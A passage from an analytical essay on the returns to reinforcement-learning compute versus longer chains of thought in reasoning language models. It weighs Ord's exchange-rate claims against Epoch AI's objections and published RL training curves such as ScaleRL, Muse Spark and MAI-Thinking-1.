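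At 3.5 Sonnet's length, the estimated benefit of RL is between 4 and 9 points, which counts against Hendrycks's view for short answers. Nine points on GPQA Diamond is still a useful improvement, since it removes a fifth of the older model's errors, but most of the improvement in the headline score is missing at that length. The data can't settle the matter for long answers, because Epoch AI tested 3.5 Sonnet only at its usual length and so has no score for it at, say, 20,000 tokens. If the older model had gained nothing from the extra tokens, Hendrycks could fairly say that RL makes an enormous difference at that budget.

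The results are much weaker evidence against You's claim, which is about what happens after the first reasoning models, while the Sonnet pair covers only the first step. A 30-fold increase in tokens between these two models is what one would expect if he were right. But he also expected RL to run into its own limits. In an essay for Epoch AI, he argued that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months for long, and that its growth would slow, perhaps within a year, to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

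Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) partly supports both Ord and You. It agrees with Ord that the gains from RL come largely with longer chains of thought. It also reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning considerably less wordy in the next version of Sonnet, and that newer models often need fewer tokens to reach a given score. These findings give some support to You's argument, but they don't show whether reaching a new highest score still takes a longer chain.

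Ord considers comparing successive generations of reasoning models the more important test. Ideally, a developer would give one base model ten times as much RL and see whether the line on his chart moves up, gets steeper, or only extends further to the right. Outsiders can't easily do this with released models, because each new release also includes improvements unrelated to RL, which make the RL boost look larger than it is.

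## Comparing the returns to RL training with the returns to longer thinking

OpenAI published two charts for o1, one plotting AIME scores against RL compute and the other plotting them against inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the slopes of the two lines and concludes that it takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute to get the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

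### Reading the two slopes

The two charts have the same vertical axis. OpenAI first published them without numbers on the compute axes, but Ord judged that each of those axes covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude. His preprint reproduces another version with relative compute numbers, which confirm his reading. Because these numbers are only ratios, outsiders still can't tell how much compute either chart involves.

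Ord also uses a chart from OpenAI's launch video for o3, which shows scores on another version of the AIME. The chart covers three orders of magnitude of RL compute for o1 and one more for o3.

| Chart | Increase in compute | Score | Slope | Factor needed for 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | about 4,300 |
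| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | about 7,400 |

The last column is 10 raised to the power of 60 divided by the slope. Ord's figure of 10,000 is therefore rounded up. It corresponds to a slope of 15, exactly half the inference slope. With that slope, RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain. Using 10 times the RL compute then gives the same gain as using about three times the tokens (the square root of 10 is 3.2), and using 10,000 times the RL compute gives the same gain as using 100 times the tokens.

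Small errors in reading the charts matter more than the rounding, because the slope is in an exponent. Suppose Ord misread the o1 training chart by up to three points at each end. The true rise could then be anywhere from 27 to 39 points, and the compute factor needed to gain 60 points could be anywhere from 28,000 down to 1,200. Fitting logistic curves instead of straight lines gives a factor of about 11,000 for the o1 chart and 4,500 for the one that includes o3. All these figures are far above 100, so it is much safer to say that RL had the shallower slope on this benchmark than to rely on any particular number.

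Chains of thought usually lengthen during RL, so the RL line probably includes some benefit from longer answers. The chart doesn't show how long o1's answers were at each stage, but the return to RL at a fixed length may be even lower than Ord's slope suggests.

Longer chains also increase the compute needed for each training step, which could help explain why the slope is so shallow. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps taken so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A developer who uses 100 times as much compute then gets only ten times as many steps. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length. Controlling length during training might make the slope somewhat steeper.

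Ord offers a different explanation, that RL gives a model very little information to learn from. He estimates that it provides less than a ten-thousandth as much per unit of compute as pretraining. This explains why RL needs so much compute, but a constant gap only shifts the line to the right without flattening it. The gap has to grow during training to affect the slope, as it would if each reward came after a longer and longer chain.

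It's also unclear how far the two-to-one ratio extends beyond competition maths. Ord finds roughly the same inference slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OTIS Mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, though he says other combinations of model and benchmark often gain less from longer thinking. He knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI for anything except the AIME. He argues that other leading companies can't be getting notably better returns, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's, but companies could also reach similar performance with different mixtures of pretraining, RL and longer thinking.

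### Token savings between generations

Ord next looks for the same trade-off between RL training and inference compute in released models. He uses OpenAI charts that compare an older and a newer model at several levels of inference compute. If the lines are roughly parallel, the horizontal gap between them shows the ratio of tokens the two models need for the same score. By his rule, a model with ten times as much RL training should need about a third as many tokens.

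*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reports an order-of-magnitude increase in training compute as OpenAI scaled up RL for o3. Ord finds that o3 matches o1's performance at about a third of the cost, as his rule predicts. But OpenAI titles its charts of the two models "Cost vs performance". If the horizontal axis shows dollars, a lower price per token could explain part of the difference, and the saving in tokens could be less than threefold. o3 may also have started from a better base model than o1.

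Ord finds another threefold saving from o3 to GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real faults in software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 used 50% to 80% fewer output tokens than o3 across several kinds of task, a saving of two to five times. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a much smaller saving on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, where GPT-5 at high effort used 22% fewer tokens than o3.

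GPT-5 also scored higher in that comparison, with 74.9% against 69.1%. To match that score, o3 would have needed more tokens than it used. If o3 gained 16 points with every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need 2.3 times as many to close the gap, and GPT-5's saving at equal scores would again be about threefold. The 16-point slope is an assumption, so this shows only that the two figures are compatible. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and says this prompt did not help o3.

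The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence for Ord's rule than the o3 one because Ord has no separate figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He says only that the saving would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, and we can't use the saving to test the rule without knowing whether it did.

A later comparison shows a larger reduction in tokens. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million, or 8.6 times fewer. If RL alone were responsible for this reduction, Ord's rule would imply about 74 times as much RL compute.

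Model size probably explains part of this. OpenAI describes o4-mini as a smaller model, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching the score fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token. A larger model does more computation per token, so it may need fewer tokens even without additional RL.

For the newest models, the test often fails because the lines are flat, as with Claude Opus 5 on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. On a flat line, a one-point difference between two models could be equivalent to almost any multiple of the token budget. A usable comparison needs results over a range of token budgets on a benchmark that is still difficult for both models.

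Even on a suitable benchmark, the horizontal gap reflects everything that changed between two releases, including better pretraining, new tools and different prompts. It also reflects training aimed at brevity, such as Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4, which might save many tokens for little compute. GPT-5 pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5, makes parallel attempts to improve its answers, so its token use doesn't measure the length of one chain of thought. If o3 did have ten times as much RL as o1, such changes make the threefold saving more likely to overstate RL's contribution than to understate it.

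### From RL compute to a GPT-sized jump

Ord claims that RL compute would have to grow about a million-fold to match one jump between GPT generations. He takes such a jump to be a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which he equates with about 1,000 times the inference compute, citing two earlier studies. By his rule, matching the gain from 1,000 times the inference compute takes a million times the RL compute.

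He illustrates this with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs. A million-fold increase would require replacing each GPU with five new data centers the size of the original one and running them on five years' worth of the world's electricity production.

The step from training to inference is weak. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. He then varied the size of the search during play. On a 9×9 board, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the inference compute. At that rate, 100 times the training compute would replace about 225 times the inference compute, well short of 1,000.

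AlphaZero's self-play is also a form of RL, so the study involves no pretraining and can't establish an exchange rate for it. If anything, the study counts against Ord's rule, because in Hex ten times as much RL replaced 15 times the inference compute, rather than the three times his rule predicts. But small networks playing a board game are too different from language models for this result to refute the rule.

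The other study is closer to language models but much less exact. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examined several techniques, such as shrinking a trained model or having it write a chain of thought. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save around one order of magnitude of compute, and their warning that they "can't give precise numbers" for the general case. Ord needs two orders of magnitude, so he has to assume that techniques combine well or that the trade-off continues further than Villalobos and Atkinson claimed.

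The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, summarises the trade-off as one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute making up for one order of magnitude less training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also checks this against scores on GPQA Diamond. To reach 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. MIRI gives this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is very close to Jones's result. The difference in inference compute may be smaller still, because models with less training compute are often smaller and use less compute per token.

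The choice of exchange rate changes Ord's result enormously:

| Source of the exchange rate | Inference equal to 100 times the training | RL equal to it under Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's round figure | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Jones | 225 times | about 51,000 times |
| MIRI's token counts | about 207 times | about 43,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson's range, as MIRI gives it | 100 to 10,000 times | 10,000 to 100,000,000 times |

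An estimate of tens of thousands is therefore at least as defensible as a million. Even that increase is out of reach, because scaling up Grok 4's training 50,000-fold would take 50,000 data centers the size of the original. Ord's practical conclusion is still right despite his weak estimate, as long as the RL slope he measured still holds.

But the slope comes from charts that cover two to four orders of magnitude on one kind of maths problem, and Ord extends it to six orders of magnitude. He also treats equal gains in a benchmark score as equivalent. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion hosted by Tremlett and Ord, he acknowledges that RL improves only a subset of abilities, mainly those where a program can check the answer and which the industry cares enough about to train. Pretraining improved models more broadly, so an RL programme that matched a GPT-sized jump on maths benchmarks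 could still leave the model much weaker at other tasks than the pretraining jump would have.

### Why poor returns were still a bargain

RL was a good investment at first because developers were spending so little on it. Ord supposes that RL cost 1% as much as pretraining for o1 and 10% as much for o3. That tenfold increase in RL would have raised the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining cost.

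| RL cost, before and after | Total training cost, before and after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

On Ord's straight line, every row gives about the same improvement. He estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a million-fold since they began, while no more than doubling the total cost of training. xAI's chart from the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 suggests the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind.

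Ord's view of how much cheap scaling remained has shifted a little. In his original post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, he expected one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended, while the preprint allows for a factor of 10 or 100. In the February 2026 discussion, he thought RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. He expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027.

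Whether a developer should prefer more RL or longer thinking also depends on how much people will use the model. Let R be what the developer currently spends on RL, and I what it expects to spend on inference over the model's lifetime. A tenfold increase in RL costs an extra 9R. By Ord's rule, tripling the tokens in every answer gives the same improvement and costs an extra 2I. More RL is cheaper when

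9R < 2I, or I > 4.5R.

Suppose a developer spends 1 unit on RL and expects to spend 100 on inference. Tripling the tokens would cost another 200 units. The first tenfold increase in RL would cost 9 units and the second 90, so both are cheaper than tripling the tokens. The third would cost 900, so at that point the developer should let the model think for longer instead.

This calculation assumes that all answers get three times as long. If users ask for more thinking only on hard questions, and hard questions account for a tenth of inference spending, tripling their tokens costs 0.2I. More RL is then cheaper only if I exceeds 45R. Developers also have to pay for training before they know how popular a model will be or how soon they will replace it. Both considerations favour longer thinking, and they matter more as RL runs get larger.

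Under Ord's rule, a 1% increase in inference compute improves the score twice as much as a 1% increase in RL compute, so the cheapest way to reach a given score is to spend twice as much on inference as on RL. More generally, a developer should divide its spending between the two in proportion to how much a 1% increase in each improves the score.

This explains the 3:1:2 division between pretraining, RL and inference that Ord suggests in the discussion with Tremlett. By his exchange rates, the same improvement takes two orders of magnitude of pretraining, six of RL or three of inference. The gains per order of magnitude are therefore in the ratio 1/2 to 1/6 to 1/3, or 3:1:2. Using Jones's 225 instead of 1,000 for inference would reduce pretraining's 3 to about 2.4. Ord also expects that figure to fall because developers are running out of high-quality text for pretraining.

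In a 3:1:2 division, RL gets a third as much compute as pretraining. A developer that already uses equal compute for both therefore either values abilities that only RL can teach or has found better returns to RL than Ord's charts show.

### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that longer thinking is often more efficient for problems a model can already solve with enough inference compute. It adds that he may underestimate the returns to inference, since he mostly leaves out methods such as taking the best of many attempts. Its main objection is that the evidence for the RL slope is thin. The o1 charts have only a few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

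The version of the charts with relative compute labels largely resolves the complaint about the axes, but it doesn't add more points or show what else OpenAI may have changed during training. The o3 chart helps by covering a wider range, but it combines results from two models that may differ in base model and training methods.

Epoch AI also argues that RL lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. The gain from RL on those tasks can't be expressed as a number of extra tokens. If the older model levels off at 40% however long it thinks, and the newer one reaches 60%, the horizontal gap between their lines at 60% is infinite. Ord compares models only at scores that both can reach, which leaves out this benefit. Epoch AI accepts, however, that such tasks usually need long outputs as well, and so remain expensive to run.

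OpenAI's programming results are some evidence that more RL can take a model beyond what its predecessor achieved with a great deal of inference. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version of o1 with further RL on programming problems, which raised its rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1673 to 1807. Generating many programs and selecting among them with a strategy designed by OpenAI's researchers raised the rating further, to 2214. An early version of o3, with more RL and no such strategy, reached 2724.

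The same paper reports results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The specialised o1 scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem and 362 when OpenAI allowed it 10,000. A later version of o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions. OpenAI chose the 50 of 1,024 attempts that had used the most inference compute, so the score still depended partly on long thinking. The paper doesn't report how much compute either model used, and this version of o3 had newer training data, so we can't calculate the return to RL from the comparison.

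Epoch AI's strongest objection is that the evidence is old. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was a small part of the total cost, so the company had little reason to make it efficient. Developers have probably improved their methods since then, especially by using better and more varied training tasks. They have also spent much of their effort extending RL to new subjects, which wouldn't show up in a chart of maths scores.

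Ord's rule would change if better training methods made the slope steeper, but not if they only cut the compute needed by a constant factor, which would give developers a one-off gain. Epoch AI points to ScaleRL, a training method whose slope was more than twice that of a standard method, though in experiments much smaller than the training of o1 or o3. If better methods doubled the slope on o1's training chart to 33 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points would take about 66 times the compute instead of 4,300. RL would then scale slightly better than longer thinking did for o1.

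## What published RL training curves show

The o1 and o3 charts leave out so much that outsiders can't tell how far their slopes reflect RL itself. Other groups have since published training curves with more detail about their methods. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for experiments that mostly changed one training choice at a time. They combined the best choices into ScaleRL, the method Epoch AI cited in its reply to Ord.

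### The sigmoid law

Most of these experiments use a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues first trained it to imitate worked reasoning, so it could already write long chains of thought when RL began. They then trained it by RL on about 52,000 maths problems and held back another 1,000. Every 100 steps they measured pass@1 on the held-back problems, averaging over 16 attempts at each. A response could run to about 14,000 tokens, including 12,288 for the chain of thought. If the chain of thought reached its limit, the software inserted a message that time was up, and the model had to answer.

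They describe the results with a sigmoid, or S-shaped, law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is RL training compute in GPU-hours and R(C) is the pass rate (not the RL compute, as in S(R, T)). R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. This is the logistic curve from earlier with a ceiling of A instead of 100%. If f is the share of the eventual gain made so far, then

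ln(f / (1 − f)) = B ln(C / C_mid).

The standard ScaleRL run has a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. With that B, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes about ten times the compute. At ten times the midpoint compute, the model has made almost 99% of its gain, and another 100-fold increase would add less than one percentage point. A straight line with Ord's slope would predict a gain of about 30 points from the same increase. So Ord may have overestimated the gains from RL when he extended his line over six orders of magnitude, at least for a developer who keeps the same model, problems and length limit.

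Khatri and colleagues fitted the law to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a larger run and then trained for another 50,000. The total was close to R1-Zero's, but on newer chips. The pass rate followed the predicted curve and levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same first half of the run gave a ceiling of 100%. The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbs quickly and doesn't yet follow the curve.

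This ceiling applies to problems from the same collection as the training set. Scores on the AIME also rose steadily, but Khatri and colleagues didn't set out to predict results on other tests.

### What moved the ceiling and what moved only the speed

Three repeat runs of ScaleRL had ceilings within 1.5 points of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat 2 points as the margin of error. Several changes moved the ceiling by more than that:

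| Run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (C_mid, GPU-hours) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Length limit raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Flaws in a training method can also lower the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates also helped a lot.

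Once the recipe was complete, individual choices mattered less. Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings stayed within the margin of error, and the versions differed mainly in how fast they approached them. The choices tested included how to scale the rewards, how to average over answers of different lengths, and whether to drop problems the model had already mastered.

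Of the two parameters that set the speed, only B affects Ord's rule, because a lower midpoint is a one-off saving.

Raising the length limit made training much slower at first. The midpoint rose by a factor of 4.4, while B hardly changed. According to the fitted curves, after 5,000 GPU-hours the run with the shorter limit had made 79% of its eventual gain and the run with the longer limit only 18%. If both runs started from the same pass rate, between zero and 40%, the curves cross between 28,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared them at 10,000 GPU-hours would have concluded that a longer limit makes the model worse.

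Part of the delay comes from the compute needed to sample longer answers, since 64 of the 80 GPUs in the standard setup only generated answers.

The higher ceiling of 64.5% is modest evidence that longer thinking helps. The 3.5-point rise is not far above the margin of error, and a larger batch produced the same rise with the original length limit. The larger model gained 10 points and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. The comparison between length limits also combines two effects, because a model trained with the longer limit has more practice with long chains and can write longer ones when tested. Testing that model with the 14,000-token limit would show how much of the 3.5 points came from the training alone.

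### Straight lines over shorter ranges

Other researchers fit the log-linear law described earlier, score = a + b log₁₀(C), which has no ceiling. Over a short range of C, it can fit the data as well as the sigmoid does.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested which law predicts better. They trained the 14-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-14B once on maths problems alone and once on maths and coding problems. They fitted both laws to benchmark scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total as at step 200.

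Their log-linear fits give slopes that can be compared with Ord's. Converted to percentage points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours, they are:

| Benchmark | Trained on maths | Trained on maths and code |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 21.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Ord's slopes of 15.5 and 16.5 for OpenAI's models fall within the range for the AIME, which makes his reading of those charts seem more believable. But the slope for coding is much lower, even when the training included coding problems. Only about a tenth of the problems in the mixed set involved coding, so a run devoted to code might do better. Even the two AIME papers have quite different slopes in the mixed run. An RL slope measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to other tasks.

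Neither the straight line nor the sigmoid was consistently better at extrapolation. The run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, and the sigmoid better predicted its scores on the maths and planning benchmarks and its average score. Predictions for maths were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

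Doubling the compute is a fairly easy test, since it is an increase of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. At a slope of 13 points per order of magnitude, the line predicts a gain of about 4 points.

The estimated ceilings were much less reliable than these short forecasts. For LiveCodeBench in the mixed run, Cheng and colleagues fitted the same scores twice and got a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. In the maths-only run, the best fit had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. That run was far too short to show where the curve would level off.

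Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the laws are hard to tell apart. They model RL as shifting probability towards reasoning strategies that earn rewards. In this model, both laws approximate the true curve over a limited range, with an error that shrinks with the square of the range's width. Either law should therefore fit well over a short range, and a good fit there is of little use for predicting what happens after another hundredfold increase.

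### Curves from Meta and Microsoft

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) includes RL curves for Muse Spark, the company's first model after Llama 4. Pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy also improved smoothly on tasks outside the training set, so the model had learned more than the answers to the training problems.

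Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the variety of its reasoning. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the model can still find rare solutions, and Cheng and colleagues found cases where pass@1 rose but pass@1,024 fell.

The number of steps also doesn't show how much compute each step used. Cheng and colleagues note that their steps took more GPU-hours as answers grew longer. Based on their two sets of fits, ten times as many steps used roughly 25 times as many GPU-hours. If compute per step grew the same way for Muse Spark, its curve would be noticeably shallower when plotted against compute. Outsiders can't convert its steps to compute because, as *Life After Llama* points out, Meta hasn't disclosed the model's size or training methods.

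Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model whose scores on maths, competitive programming and software repair also rose log-linearly over thousands of RL steps. Microsoft tried to keep AI-generated text out of pretraining, and did not train the base model on chains of thought written to teach reasoning. This avoids the contamination that complicates comparisons using DeepSeek-V3.

The curve for maths and competitive programming combines multiple runs and base models. When training collapsed, or when a better base model became available, Microsoft AI trained a base model to imitate about a million successful answers from the earlier training, then resumed RL from there. Some of the rise therefore comes from better pretraining.

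Microsoft AI also raised the length limit during training, doubling it repeatedly from 8,000 tokens per answer to 128,000. The company started low to save compute, since a weak model rarely needs a long chain of thought. As a result, the model at the end of the curve could write 16 times as much as the one at the start. The final model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, but the curve can't show what it would have scored within 8,000 tokens.

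### How much of a training curve is longer thinking

Like o1's training chart, all these curves can include some gain from longer answers. If the gains from RL and from length add up, the measured slope is

measured slope = RL slope at fixed length + inference slope × g,

where g is the number of orders of magnitude by which answers lengthen for every tenfold increase in RL compute. If answers double in length, g is 0.30.

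OpenAI hasn't published g for o1, but with the slopes of 16.5 for RL and 30 for inference, it makes a large difference:

| Growth in answer length per tenfold RL compute | Points from longer answers | Points from RL at fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 |
| 1.5 times | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| 2 times | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 times | 14.3 | 2.2 |

The results from Cheng and colleagues allow a rough guess at g for one model. Their slopes per tenfold increase in steps are about 1.4 times their slopes per tenfold increase in GPU-hours, which implies that total GPU-hours grew roughly as the number of steps to the power of 1.4. If GPU-hours per step are proportional to answer length, answers became about 1.9 times as long with each tenfold increase in total GPU-hours.

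If o1's answers lengthened at that rate, a little over half of its measured RL slope would come from longer thinking. This estimate is speculative because it combines results from two very different models and GPU time isn't exactly proportional to answer length. Still, it suggests the overlap between RL and longer thinking is too large to ignore.

ScaleRL's standard run is closer to RL at a fixed length, because the length limit stayed at about 14,000 tokens throughout. Average length could still rise within that limit, so some of the gain may come from longer thinking.

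### Training with a penalty on length

Developers can push length the other way by making long answers less rewarding. Microsoft AI subtracted a penalty from each answer's reward:

penalty = 0.25 × pass rate on the problem × (answer length / maximum length).

For an answer that uses half the maximum length, the penalty is 0.1 if the model solves the problem 80% of the time and 0.0125 if it solves it only 10% of the time. Correct answers to a problem otherwise earn about the same reward, so the penalty trains the model to prefer the shorter ones, mainly on easy problems.

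The penalty per token halved each time Microsoft AI doubled the maximum length, and the company removed the penalty at 128,000 tokens. It evidently considered brevity less important than letting the model explore long chains of reasoning on the hardest problems.

Khatri and colleagues replaced ScaleRL's forced interruptions with a much narrower length penalty, which began at 12,000 tokens and reached its maximum at 14,000. This didn't improve performance. The experiment compared two ways of enforcing a length limit, so it doesn't show what happens when answers get much shorter.

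Meta reports a more dramatic effect, which it calls thought compression. It trained Muse Spark to give correct answers subject to a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including the AIME, the model went through three phases:

1. Accuracy rose as the model thought for longer.
2. The penalty took effect, and the model learned to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens.
3. The chains grew longer again, and accuracy rose further.

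The second phase is the best evidence here that RL can improve a model at a fixed length. Meta gives only the direction of each change, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. If the number of tokens halves while accuracy stays the same, and the inference slope is 30, then halving the tokens should have lowered accuracy by 9 points. Further RL must therefore have added 9 points at the shorter length.

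Such a gain may not carry over to longer answers. If the model has mostly learned to leave out repetition and needless checking, it will do much better than before under a tight token budget but no better under a generous one. Leaving these out would still save money, and it would help explain why newer generations of models use fewer tokens.

Muse Spark does seem to use fewer tokens than its rivals. According to the personal blog monkfrom.earth, it used 58 million output tokens on a set of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. However, both models scored higher and differ from Muse Spark in many other ways, so the penalty may explain only part of the gap in token use.

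The third phase fits Ord's view better. After learning to use fewer tokens, Muse Spark reached higher accuracy by writing longer chains again. To find out how much of this improvement needed the extra length, Meta would have to test the final model with a limit set to the number of tokens it used at the most concise point in training.

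## Whether the two gains can be separated at all

Reversing Ord's order, by adding the longer thinking before the training, requires a score that nobody has published: what Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get on MATH level 5 if it wrote 30 times as many tokens. Call its gain from those tokens x points. If 3.5 Sonnet really was the base model, the four scores are:

| | 3.5 Sonnet's usual length | 30 times as long |
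|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 57% | 57% + x |
| After RL | 63% | 91% |

### How the order changes the answer

Adding RL first gives it 6 points and leaves 28 for length. Adding length first gives length x points and leaves 34 − x for RL. The two answers differ by the interaction term,

S(R₁, T₁) − S(R₁, T₀) − S(0, T₁) + S(0, T₀) = 28 − x,

which is how much more the extra tokens help after RL than before it. If x is 28, the interaction is zero and the order makes no difference. If x is 0, RL's share of the improvement is 18% when it comes first and 100% when it comes second.

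One compromise is to average each one's gain over the two orders, which gives RL 20 − x/2 points and length 14 + x/2. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint profit between partners. Ord doesn't make this calculation, which is only arithmetic on his 6 and 28 points.

| Gain of the older model from 30 times the tokens (x) | Points to RL, added first | Points to RL, added second | Average |
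|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6 | 40 | 23 |
| 0 | 6 | 34 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 28 | 17 |
| 14 | 6 | 20 | 13 |
| 28 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With x at 0, RL alone adds 6 points, length alone adds nothing, and the other 28 points need both. Averaging splits those 28 points equally, which gives RL 20 points in total and length 14. This average, the Shapley value, is a rule for sharing credit, and it provides no information about causes beyond what is in the four scores.

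Switching to log-odds removes the interaction only if x is about 32 points. If x is small, the interaction is still strong.

Practical decisions usually depend on a single, well-defined difference between two scores. A 3.7 Sonnet user who pays for extended thinking gains 28 points, whatever x is. A developer who is willing to serve long answers gains 34 − x points by doing the RL. Ord's split gives the figure the user needs, but it could badly understate what the developer would lose by skipping RL.

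### What a base model gains from extra tokens

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a model think for longer by suppressing the marker that ends its chain of thought and adding the word "Wait", a crude technique they call budget forcing. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to imitate 1,000 worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. This training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. Budget forcing then raised it to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains flattened at six forced continuations, and forcing too many can send the model into repetitive loops.

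So a model needs very little training to make good use of a long chain of thought, and that training doesn't have to be RL. But the solutions used to train *s1* came from a Google reasoning model, so *s1* probably benefited from RL that Google had already done. Muennighoff and colleagues also gave the original chat model more inference by taking a majority vote over up to 64 of its answers, but it still didn't match the trained model.

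*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most, and perhaps all, of the rise in the *s1* curve to cutting chains short at the low end. At the high end, adding a fourth "Wait" raised the score, but adding a fifth lowered it. A model cut off halfway through a long solution will usually do worse than one that has learned to be brief, so measuring S(R₁, T₀) by cutting chains short makes the inference boost look too large.

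Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, start from a real base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a version that they trained by RL. They tested both on 120 AIME problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, then changed how the base model wrote its answers:

| Model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
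| Base model, with the RL model's choice at about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The RL model nearly always begins with "Alright", and copying that word recovered 35% of the gain from RL. The figure is rough, because "Alright, I" recovered only about half as much, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

Inserting "Wait" made the base model's answers worse. In another version of the experiment, software inserted the word whenever it was among the model's five most probable next tokens. All 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, though the RL model itself uses the word about 5.7 times per answer. A fixed rule interrupts sound reasoning as well as unsound. So x could easily be negative for a real base model on hard problems if forced reflection is the only tool. Crediting length first would then give RL more than 100% of the improvement.

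#### Spending the tokens on rewriting

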